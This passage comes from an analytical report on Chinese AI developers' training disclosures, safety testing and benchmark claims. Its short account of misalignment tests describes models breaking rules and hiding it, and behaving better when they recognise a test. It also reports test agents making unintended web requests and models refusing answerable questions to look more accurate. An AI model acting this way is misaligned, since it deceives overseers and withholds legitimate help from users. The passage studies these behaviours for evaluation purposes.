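| 10% | 8% | 0.8 | Keeps the token with a weight of 0.8 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2 | Ignores the token |
| 10% | 60% | 6 | Ignores the token |

On Ring-1T, ordinary GRPO caused both the gradients and the mismatch to rise rapidly, and Ant published curves showing that IcePop brought them under control. Ant compared IcePop more carefully with GRPO and an earlier correction called TIS on a much smaller model. IcePop scored highest of the three on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Ant wrote that it improved the starting score of 63% "by over 14%", which could mean a final score of about 72% if the gain is relative, or about 77% if it is in percentage points.

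MiniMax gives the better diagnosis, because it identified the layer responsible and a fix that removed most of the error. But its explanation may apply mainly to M1's unusual design, and MiniMax noted that the issue had not appeared in smaller dense models with ordinary attention. Ant's fix is easier to reuse. Ant discloses the complete formula and both thresholds, so another developer can try it without first finding the source of the error.

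Ant is also more open about what remained unsolved. In the limitations section of *Every Step Evolves*, Ant writes that IcePop does not make the two engines fully consistent and that small numerical differences are still a "latent source of instability". Researchers were still working on the problem almost a year after Ring-1T's release. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, cites a newer method called KPop, which appeared in May 2026 on the website where Ant had explained IcePop.

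### Methods they gave up

Reports of abandoned methods can save other developers a lot of money, since a failed experiment on a large model may cost as much as a successful one. One example comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which can process images as well as text. Developers often start the vision encoder, the part that handles images, from SigLIP, an existing model already trained to match pictures with text. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's technical report, reports that this starting point gave persistently higher gradients with frequent spikes.

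Moonshot therefore trained K3's vision encoder from scratch. This improved stability, and the new encoder matched the SigLIP version on vision tests. Diogenes / Oratis caution that the result comes from a model of K3's size with a very large collection of images and text. A developer with much less data might still be better off with SigLIP.

MiniMax gave up the part of GRPO that stops a token from contributing to further updates once its probability has changed too much. It found that this limit was excluding words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model revises its reasoning. The limit applies to the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so rare tokens reach it quickly. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles a token's probability, while a rise from 50% to 55% increases it by only a tenth.

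Raising the limit, as the DAPO method does, worked less well for MiniMax. It instead used its own method, CISPO, which caps the weight of such tokens but never removes them. In a test on AIME 2024, CISPO matched DAPO with half as many training steps. MiniMax ran this test on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense Alibaba model, although it says the problem was especially severe in M1's design. The test supports CISPO in general, but it isn't direct evidence of how much CISPO helped M1.

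Ant's best example is also GRPO, which it replaced with IcePop when it trained Ring-1T to reason. It returned to GRPO for a later stage that covered general tasks such as creative writing. Answers in that stage could be up to about 33,000 tokens long, half the maximum in the reasoning stage. Ant doesn't explain the choice, but GRPO may have been good enough there because the mismatch builds up less in shorter answers.

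MiniMax found that excluding tokens hurt learning, while Ant found that it made learning stable. These findings conflict only partly, because the two companies excluded tokens for different reasons. MiniMax excluded tokens whose probabilities had changed since the last set of attempts, and Ant excluded tokens on which the two engines disagreed. But a word like "Wait" could be in both groups. Ant could settle part of the conflict by publishing which tokens IcePop ignores most often.

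### Defects in the released models

Among the giants, Ant gives the clearest list of defects left unsolved at release. It says its Ring-1T model is expensive to run when it reasons at length and needs more training in using tools. The model can also mix languages and show "identity confusion", which usually means giving wrong answers about what it is or who made it. Ant blames these last two problems on impure data and insufficient regularization (techniques that discourage a model from learning accidental patterns).

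Identity confusion can be a sign that the training data contained another chatbot's answers, but Ant doesn't say what the impurities were or how often any of these defects occur. On the four-step scale, these admissions are closer to vague than specific, although a user could test for the defects with the released weights.

The best example from a startup is MiniMax's acknowledgment that M1 was behind DeepSeek's updated R1 in mathematics and coding competitions. On AIME 2025, the stronger version of M1 scored 76.9%, against 87.5% for R1. This is more precise than Ant's list, but customers can't tell from a low competition score what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

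Other weaknesses appear only in the tables of scores. On Aider, a test of editing computer code, Ring-1T scored 78.57, more than ten points below each of the other four models. Ant's discussion of coding describes two other tests, on which Ring-1T did well, but doesn't mention Aider. DeepSeek wrote that V4-Pro's base model improved on its predecessors in almost all categories, but its table shows the model scoring 59.2 on BigCodeBench, a programming test, down from 63.9 for V3.2.

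Tencent published something much rarer, error rates for its own products. On the model card for Hy3, Tencent reported the following improvements, apparently compared with the preview version:

| Type of error | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) | 12.5% | 5.4% | 57% |
| Commonsense errors | 25.4% | 12.7% | 50% |
| Problems in conversations with several turns | 17.4% | 7.9% | 55% |

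These claims of progress are also admissions about the finished model. By Tencent's own count, Hy3 still made commonsense errors in about one in eight cases. Few companies give customers a number like this. The improvements may well be real, since they followed the product feedback Tencent gathered after the preview.

But all three results come from internal tests that Tencent doesn't describe, and the meaning of "5.4%" depends on what Tencent counted. Suppose a model writes 100 answers with ten factual claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The hallucination rate is 5% per claim, but if each false claim is in a different answer, it is 50% per answer.

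The number of test questions also matters, because a measured rate of 5.4% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points with 200 answers but about one point with 2,000. Readers would also need to know how often the model declined to answer. Tencent trained Hy3 to say when it lacked evidence, which is usually good behaviour, but a model can also lower its hallucination rate by refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

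Tencent's published figures don't establish whether Hy4 hallucinates more or less often than Hy3. Tencent reported a fall in hallucinations from 15.76% to 5.45%, but the lower rate seems almost identical to Hy3's on an earlier test. If the 15.76% was also Hy3's result, the same model hallucinated nearly three times as often as before, and Tencent must have changed the questions or the scoring. If it was the result for Hy4's preview version, either the preview was much worse than Hy3 or the test had become harder. To show which model hallucinates less, Tencent would have to run both finished models on the same questions and publish the results with a description of the test.

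## What safety testing do they report?

Of the nine companies, only Tencent and Moonshot have confirmed safety results for their newest flagship models. Both tested whether their models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Tencent also tested its model, Hy4, on its knowledge of biology. Neither has confirmed results on whether its model might deceive people or act against its instructions.

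### Refusals, capabilities and misalignment

Safety tests measure at least three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

In a refusal test, the tester sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. A second set contains harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers need to report both results, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests. In a content test, the tester instead checks the model's answers for problems such as insults, private information or illegal political statements.

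Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do when it complies fully with requests. Testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, which is called elicitation, because a determined attacker would do the same. In cybersecurity, software can check the result, since an attack on a practice network either works or fails. Biology is harder to test because nobody can safely let a model help make a real pathogen. Testers instead use knowledge questions, experiment-planning tasks or uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

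Misalignment tests check for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. A tester might give a model a goal that it can reach only by breaking a rule, then see whether it breaks the rule and hides that it did. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Refusal results are especially limited as evidence of safety for open-weight models. A developer can put filters around a model on its own website, but the downloaded weights don't include them, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Capability results remain relevant because they describe what the model could do without those protections.

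The table shows what each company reported. "Unconfirmed" again means the company may have published something.

| Company and model | Refusals and content | Dangerous capabilities | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy4 preview (August 2026) | Not stated in the model card | Not stated in the model card | Not stated in the model card |
| Tencent Hy4 (November 2026) | Unconfirmed | Cyber and biology; no confirmed scores | Unconfirmed |
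| Moonshot Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Unconfirmed | Cyber: 81.0%, against 90.5% without risk-reduction measures | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| MiniMax M3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Baidu ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
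| ByteDance, Ant, Xiaomi, Meituan: current models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Tencent's system card for Hy4

When it announced Hy4, Tencent (2026) promised a system card, which describes a model's risks and safeguards. It published the card with the model's weights on 20 November. According to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, the card includes results on cybersecurity and biological safety.

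To limit Hy4's hacking ability, Tencent removed training material on exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and breaking into systems. It kept material on defensive work, such as repairing flaws. Two of Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, then audited the model and found no obvious risk from its offensive abilities.

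The boundary between defensive and offensive material isn't entirely clear. IT之家 reports that Tencent counted writing proofs of concept as defensive. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates a flaw, for example by crashing a program. Defenders need it to confirm that a flaw is real, but writing one is also an early step in building an attack. Hy4 could therefore have learned how to start building an attack from its training data, even if Tencent removed everything about the later steps.

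Tencent's conclusions about biology are also hard to assess from the press coverage:

- Hy4 can't meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier, as Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report from the company's announcement.
- It knows a lot of biology but is worse at designing open-ended experiments than some of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*.
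- Its biological abilities are well below the high-risk threshold that Tencent set for itself, according to 24h's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a Vietnamese news report.

These statements are consistent, because a model can know many facts about viruses without being able to plan a new experiment. But the last claim means little unless the company defines the threshold, since it can set one so high that none of its models will reach it. Readers would also need to know how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model.

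Days after the launch, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Hong Kong that models would soon be capable enough in biology to cause harm. 24h reports that he expects this to be harder to control than hacking, because legitimate and harmful biology are harder to tell apart. He added that any company releasing open models needs to take these risks seriously.

Tencent had released the weights of Hy4 preview, a model of the same size, 83 days before it published the system card. It is unconfirmed whether Tencent restricted the preview's training data in the same way. Tencent wrote in the preview's model card that "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks". Releasing early is a sensible way to find ordinary bugs, which the next version can fix, but it works less well for dangerous capabilities because Tencent can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

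### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

Moonshot used a similar method for K3.1 Pro but published a measurement of its effect. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

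If these scores are simple success rates, the measures doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still succeeded about four times out of five and, as Moonshot acknowledged, did better than its predecessor, K3. Removing the data slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but didn't reverse it. This isn't surprising, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging one.

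Moonshot's comparison is more informative than Tencent's statement that it found no obvious risk, because it shows how much difference the precautions made relative to a version without them. But the result is self-reported and comes from a private test, and nobody has verified it independently. An outsider would need to know how many tasks there were and how hard they were to judge whether 81.0% is alarming.

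Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, so if another developer releases a more capable hacking model, Moonshot can release a more capable one too and still meet this aim. Even a model well behind the frontier could give useful help to an attacker who has no access to the best closed models.

Moonshot also argued that open-weight models can improve security, because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This benefit is real, but it comes from the same ability to find flaws that creates the risk. A developer can monitor a hosted service and update its safeguards, but it has much less control once the model's files are widely available.

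### Government tests of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the best independent evidence about a Moonshot model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test advanced models, published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 and four days before the company released the weights. They updated it on 12 August.

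The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model gets a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, with milestones along the way. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

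Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026. The last column covers the leading US models, and a dash means the assessment's text contains no number.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
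| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most reliable models |

K3 was clearly behind the leading US models but ahead of the previous best open-weight model. It did not reach ExploitBench's most serious milestone on any of the 41 flaws, so its score must come from the earlier milestones. This doesn't prove that K3 can't reach the most serious one. If it could do so on 5% of similar flaws, and the attempts were independent, it would still fail on all 41 about one time in eight.

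K3's success rate on the complete network attack is just as uncertain. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more useful because it also counts partial progress. If the successful attempt reached all 32 steps, the other nine reached about step 15 on average, roughly halfway.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that a real attack would be harder, because the practice network has no human defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end.

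The institutes also combined results from different tests on a single scale of cyber ability, where 400 points represent a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task:

odds of the stronger model = odds of the weaker model × 10^(difference in points / 400)

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one, and a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve it about 91% of the time. K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3.

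The same formula gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot's removal of the cyber data affected K3.1 Pro. If the model's scores are success rates, its odds of success fell from about 9.5 to one to about 4.3 to one, a drop of roughly 140 points. This is only an illustration, since the institutes' scale uses different tasks.

### Comparing the institutes' results with Moonshot's own

Moonshot's own cyber results for K3 are unconfirmed, so the closest comparison is with its later test of K3.1 Pro. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test, but the tests differ too much for the gap to show a huge improvement. ExploitBench involves recent flaws in one heavily protected program, while Moonshot's tasks may have been much easier. The institutes could measure the difference between the models by giving K3.1 Pro the tests they gave K3. Until somebody does, Moonshot's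 statement that the newer model outperforms its predecessor is a reason to treat the K3 assessment as a low estimate of what Moonshot's open models can now do.

The institutes' clearest finding is that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests. In the same assessment, the institutes disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full ability. The capability comparison is therefore reasonable, but the results don't show how often the public versions of the US models would have refused.

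Outside testers took a week to establish that K3 would attempt offensive work and could occasionally complete a simulated network attack. Readers would not learn this from the model's size, price or scores on ordinary coding tests. The testers did this before the weights became public, but nothing in the assessment suggests that Moonshot changed its release plans as a result. The restrictions on training data came with the next model, three months later.

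Governments have tested other models from these companies too. CAISI included cyber tasks in its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. In July 2026, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted UK AISI's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. The institute included DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that the gap had narrowed during the year. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of these companies, but the finding is the institute's own.

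### Little evidence on misaligned behaviour

No misalignment results from the nine developers are confirmed. Outsiders can run such tests on open-weight models, but the setup can greatly affect the results. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit by a single author, tested K3 on Moonshot's service with reasoning on and the provider's filter active, and on another company's computers with reasoning off and no filter.

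This design covers two ways people might use K3, but it doesn't show the effect of the filter alone. If the version without a filter behaved worse, the cause could be the missing filter, the lack of reasoning or some difference between the hosts. Testing K3 on the same host with reasoning on, once with the filter and once without, would isolate the filter's effect. A developer can easily do this because it controls both the model and the service.

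Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent disclosed unintended web browsing by AI agents it used to test other companies' models, not its own. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said it found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination in its review, and promised stronger controls on internet access and better monitoring.

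The incident shows that an agent can do something unexpected during testing even when nobody is testing for misalignment, but it isn't evidence that Hy4 is misaligned. A useful safety report would include such incidents along with planned tests, and explain what the agent was supposed to do and which controls failed.

### What Chinese regulators test

Chinese companies have to do some safety testing whether or not they publish it. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators publish lists of the services that have completed this process, but not the test results.

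A technical standard from 2024 shows what the assessment involves. The company, or an outside firm that it hires, uses three sets of questions:

1. At least 2,000 questions test the content of the answers, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
2. At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
3. At least 500 questions are ones it should answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

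The second and third sets together prevent a model from passing by refusing everything. But the thresholds measure content and refusals, and none depends on whether an attack works, so a model could meet all of them and still be very good at developing exploits.

The filing rules also apply to public services, while the main risk from an open-weight model may come from someone who runs it privately. A company can pass the assessment using filters that are not part of the weights, so the result would be meaningful for people who use its chatbot but much less so for people who download the model.

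Chinese and American evaluators also disagree about what counts as safe content. Chinese rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid several kinds of political speech. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models listed censorship and security shortcomings as possible risks to developers, consumers and US national security. Refusing to discuss a sensitive political event could help a model pass the Chinese assessment but count against it in the American one. A total safety score alone hides this conflict, so companies should report results on political content separately from results on requests for help with violence or hacking.

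China may soon regulate AI models' hacking abilities more directly. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The Indian Express reports that the draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced its restrictions. If the final rules cover downloadable weights, companies would have a strong legal reason to test for these abilities before release, though not necessarily to publish the results.

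### Voluntary commitments and safety grades

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. The commitments set no common test or pass mark, so it is difficult to show that a company has broken them.

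Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that DeepSeek still had not published a safety framework, which explains what risks a company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the index, seven independent experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

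Of the nine developers compared here, the index covers only DeepSeek. The table also includes the index's other two Chinese companies and Anthropic, which had the highest overall score. The institute counts an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

| Area | DeepSeek | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | F (0.47) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
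| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D- | D | D | B+ |

All three Chinese companies did better on current harms than on risk assessment, partly because of how the institute collected its evidence. The indicators for current harms include several public safety benchmarks, so a company can earn credit for how its models behave even if it publishes little. Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability tests, uplift trials and outside testing before release, which the experts can credit only if the company or an outside tester reports them.

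DeepSeek released V4 and its technical report about six weeks before the deadline for evidence. DeepSeek's F in risk assessment suggests that the experts found little or nothing about dangerous capabilities in the report, although they graded the company, not the report. Its overall grade fell from a D in the winter 2025 edition.

Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. But Alibaba scored almost the same as Zhipu, so missing survey answers can't fully explain DeepSeek's lower score. The experts judged Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

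The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek. The grades predate K3, K3.1 Pro and Hy4, so they don't reflect the precautions that Moonshot and Tencent announced in the autumn.

### Could the companies be testing without publishing?

Companies may run safety tests and keep the results private. They might worry that a detailed account would help attackers, or that a poor score would alarm customers and regulators. If so, an F for risk assessment would partly reflect poor disclosure rather than a lack of testing.

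Good evidence suggests that companies do at least some private testing. Chinese companies with public chatbots have to test content and refusals for their filings. Tencent already had conclusions about Hy4's cyber and biology risks on 4 November, more than two weeks before it published the system card. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with its predecessor on an internal cyber test, so it presumably has a score for K3, though its public documents don't confirm one.

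The evidence that companies privately test for everything they leave out of their reports is much weaker. The mandatory assessment doesn't require dangerous-capability tests like those the British and American institutes ran. Moonshot may also have produced its K3 result in October, when it needed a comparison for the new model, rather than before K3's release in July. The behaviour of K3's safeguards shows that any earlier testing didn't lead Moonshot to block offensive cyber work.

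Private testing is also of limited use to people who download a model. A hospital that runs K3 on its own computers becomes responsible for some of the safeguards that Moonshot manages on its hosted service, so it needs to know which requests the model refuses and which dangerous tasks the model can complete. Moonshot could share this without publishing instructions for an attack, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they reported the number of tasks, success rates and limits of their tests.

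## How well did their benchmark claims hold up?

Outsiders have seldom repeated a company's own test on the same version of its model. When they did, scores on science questions were almost identical, but one coding score differed by more than ten percentage points. The overall picture a company's chosen tests gave of its model was less reliable than the individual scores. All the confirmed comparisons involve DeepSeek or Moonshot, so we can't tell from them whether giants or startups report more accurately.

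### Why two honest scores can differ

A benchmark score depends on the test setup as well as the model. In a coding test, the model works through a harness, meaning the software, prompts and settings that let it read files, run commands and submit an answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by up to 15 percentage points for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5. The two models' scores ranged from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

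Some models may be less sensitive to the harness. Tencent reported that Hy3's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified stayed within 4% across coding tools such as CodeBuddy, Cline and KiloCode. That consistency would be useful to customers, who use different tools, but Tencent's model card doesn't give the score for each tool.

The number of attempts also matters. On ZeroBench, a visual reasoning test, Moonshot reported Kimi K3's "pass@5" score, which counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

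1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Moonshot labelled the score clearly and followed the test's official rules. Without the label, readers might have compared the score with another model's score from a single attempt.

Many models let the user set the reasoning effort, which determines how long they work on a problem before answering. Moonshot tested K3 at the highest setting. Customers who choose a lower setting may get worse results than the published scores suggest.

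A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it, if its weights are open. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, and others returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Hosts also made more mistakes with the newer model GLM-4.6 than with established ones such as Qwen3. An outside test in the first days after a release is therefore especially likely to underestimate the model.

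The way a tester connects to the model can matter even more. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own connection and the standard one on tau-bench, which tests how well a model helps a simulated user. MiniMax has an obvious interest in blaming the connection for low scores in outside tests, but Moonshot describes a plausible cause in its notes on K3. The model's answers can become very unstable if the harness doesn't give it its own earlier reasoning at each new step.

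### The matched pairs

Comparing a company's score with an outside one requires the same model version and the same test. The outside scores below come mainly from Epoch AI and CAISI (2026). Three of the companies' scores are secondhand, two from CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, and one from traeai, a Chinese-language news digest. "Unconfirmed" means a score may exist.

| Company | Model and test | Company's score | Outside score | Gap | Likely cause |
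|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 71.7 (Epoch AI) | 0.2 points higher outside | Chance |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | Exact figure unconfirmed | 90 (CAISI) | CAISI says it reproduced DeepSeek's result | No notable gap |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, SWE-bench Verified | 66, according to CodeSOTA | 54.8 (CAISI) | 11.2 points lower outside | Probably the harness |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, DeepSWE | 67.5 | 67.3 (official leaderboard) | 0.2 points lower outside | Chance or the harness |
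| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Unconfirmed | 56.2 (CAISI) | – | – |
| MiniMax | M2, SWE-bench Verified | 69.4, according to CodeSOTA | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Tencent | Hy3, SWE-bench Verified | 78 | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0, SWE-bench Pro | 59.5, according to traeai | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Baidu, ByteDance, Ant, Xiaomi | Current models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – | – |

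The strongest comparison is for DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published scores for one model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant differences. For R1, the gap was 0.2 points, far smaller than the standard error of 3.2 points. CAISI measured 72.6 for R1 on GPQA, also very close to DeepSeek's figure.

But Epoch AI's method could have detected only a large exaggeration. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a gap becomes statistically significant at about 6.3 points, so DeepSeek could have added four points to R1's score without failing Epoch AI's check. Epoch AI also warns that its result covers only one benchmark and one model per developer.

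The gap for V3.1 is much larger, but it isn't good evidence of exaggeration. CodeSOTA labels the source of its score only as "editorial", so the figure is probably DeepSeek's own but could be someone else's. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and limits on how much text a model may process. The 11-point gap is also within the range Epoch AI produced by changing only the harness.

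Moonshot published two scores for K3 on DeepSWE, another coding test, and said which harness produced each. K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own KimiCode harness and 67.3 on the official leaderboard, which used a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. The small gap suggests that K3's result doesn't depend on a harness that Moonshot had tuned for it.

Two other projects would be especially useful because they test models on recent material. MathArena uses new mathematics competitions, and SWE-rebench keeps collecting new programming tasks. A model can't have seen the answers if it finished training before they existed. Neither project has a confirmed matched pair for any of the nine companies.

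LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* offers a broader but rougher comparison of the coding scores that developers reported for 49 models with outside results and users' votes. It finds a correlation of 0.79, so developers' scores are a fairly good guide to which models are better. But the correlation would be the same if every company added ten points to its scores, so it doesn't reveal exaggeration that all developers share.

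### DeepSeek V4 Pro: one score reproduced, a broader claim in doubt

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on chips it rented itself, which avoided unreliable hosts, and used DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then checked its setup by repeating DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test, and reproduced the result. This makes it unlikely that V4's lower scores elsewhere came from a basic error in how CAISI ran the model.

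On the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old. On CAISI's nine tests, it was closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old. The table compares V4 with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model. The mathematics row averages scores from three competitions.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
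|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | No result |

V4 scored within a point of Opus 4.6 on average across the first four rows, but about 16 points behind across the last three. DeepSeek's report did not include those three tests. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used are not public either, so V4 was much less likely to have seen them in training.

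Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could the limited room for a better model to score higher on the mathematics tests, where most of the models already get more than 90%. Or V4 may be stronger at mathematics and science than at hacking and long programming tasks.

GPT-5.4 mini's results follow the same pattern. It was only about two points behind Opus 4.6 on average across the first four rows, counting each mathematics competition separately, but it was 14 points behind on the hacking test and 19 on PortBench. The easier tests therefore also failed to separate a small American model from a much stronger one. Contamination could partly explain the small gaps for both DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini, but the pattern doesn't require any misconduct specific to DeepSeek.

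CAISI combined the nine tests with a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from school examinations and estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The probability that a model solves a task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each 200-point increase triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so Opus 4.6 would solve about 75% of the time a task that V4 solves half the time. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, and its margin of error overlaps with V4's.

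The overall result depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI counted its five subject areas equally. The hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their area, and PortBench counted for half of software engineering, so V4's three weakest tests carried half of the total weight. A different, equally reasonable weighting would have put V4 closer to Opus 4.6. But CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them to make V4 look bad after seeing the scores.

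The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It also notes that Artificial Analysis' index shows a fairly steady gap between Chinese and American models, while CAISI's shows a widening one. This is a good objection to CAISI's trend line, but a weaker one to the finding that V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

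Artificial Analysis' own results also support that finding. In its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), V4 Pro scored 52 on the company's main index, against 57 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 60 for GPT-5.5. The gap was proportionally much larger on research-level physics problems, where V4 and the two other leading open-weight models scored between 4% and 12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%.

### What OpenAI's audits mean for coding scores

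SWE-bench Verified has been one of the most common coding tests in model reports. Each task comes from a real bug that programmers fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the original description of the bug and has to fix the code. It passes only if its fix passes every test in a set that the model has not seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

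In some of these tasks, the hidden tests checked for details that were not in the description. For example, one test required a function named exactly `get_annotation`, so an otherwise correct fix that used another name would fail.

The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, leaving little room to measure further progress. Tencent's page for Hy3 lists 78%, which is also close to that limit. A rival that scores 80% might be slightly better at programming, or only better at guessing what the hidden tests require.

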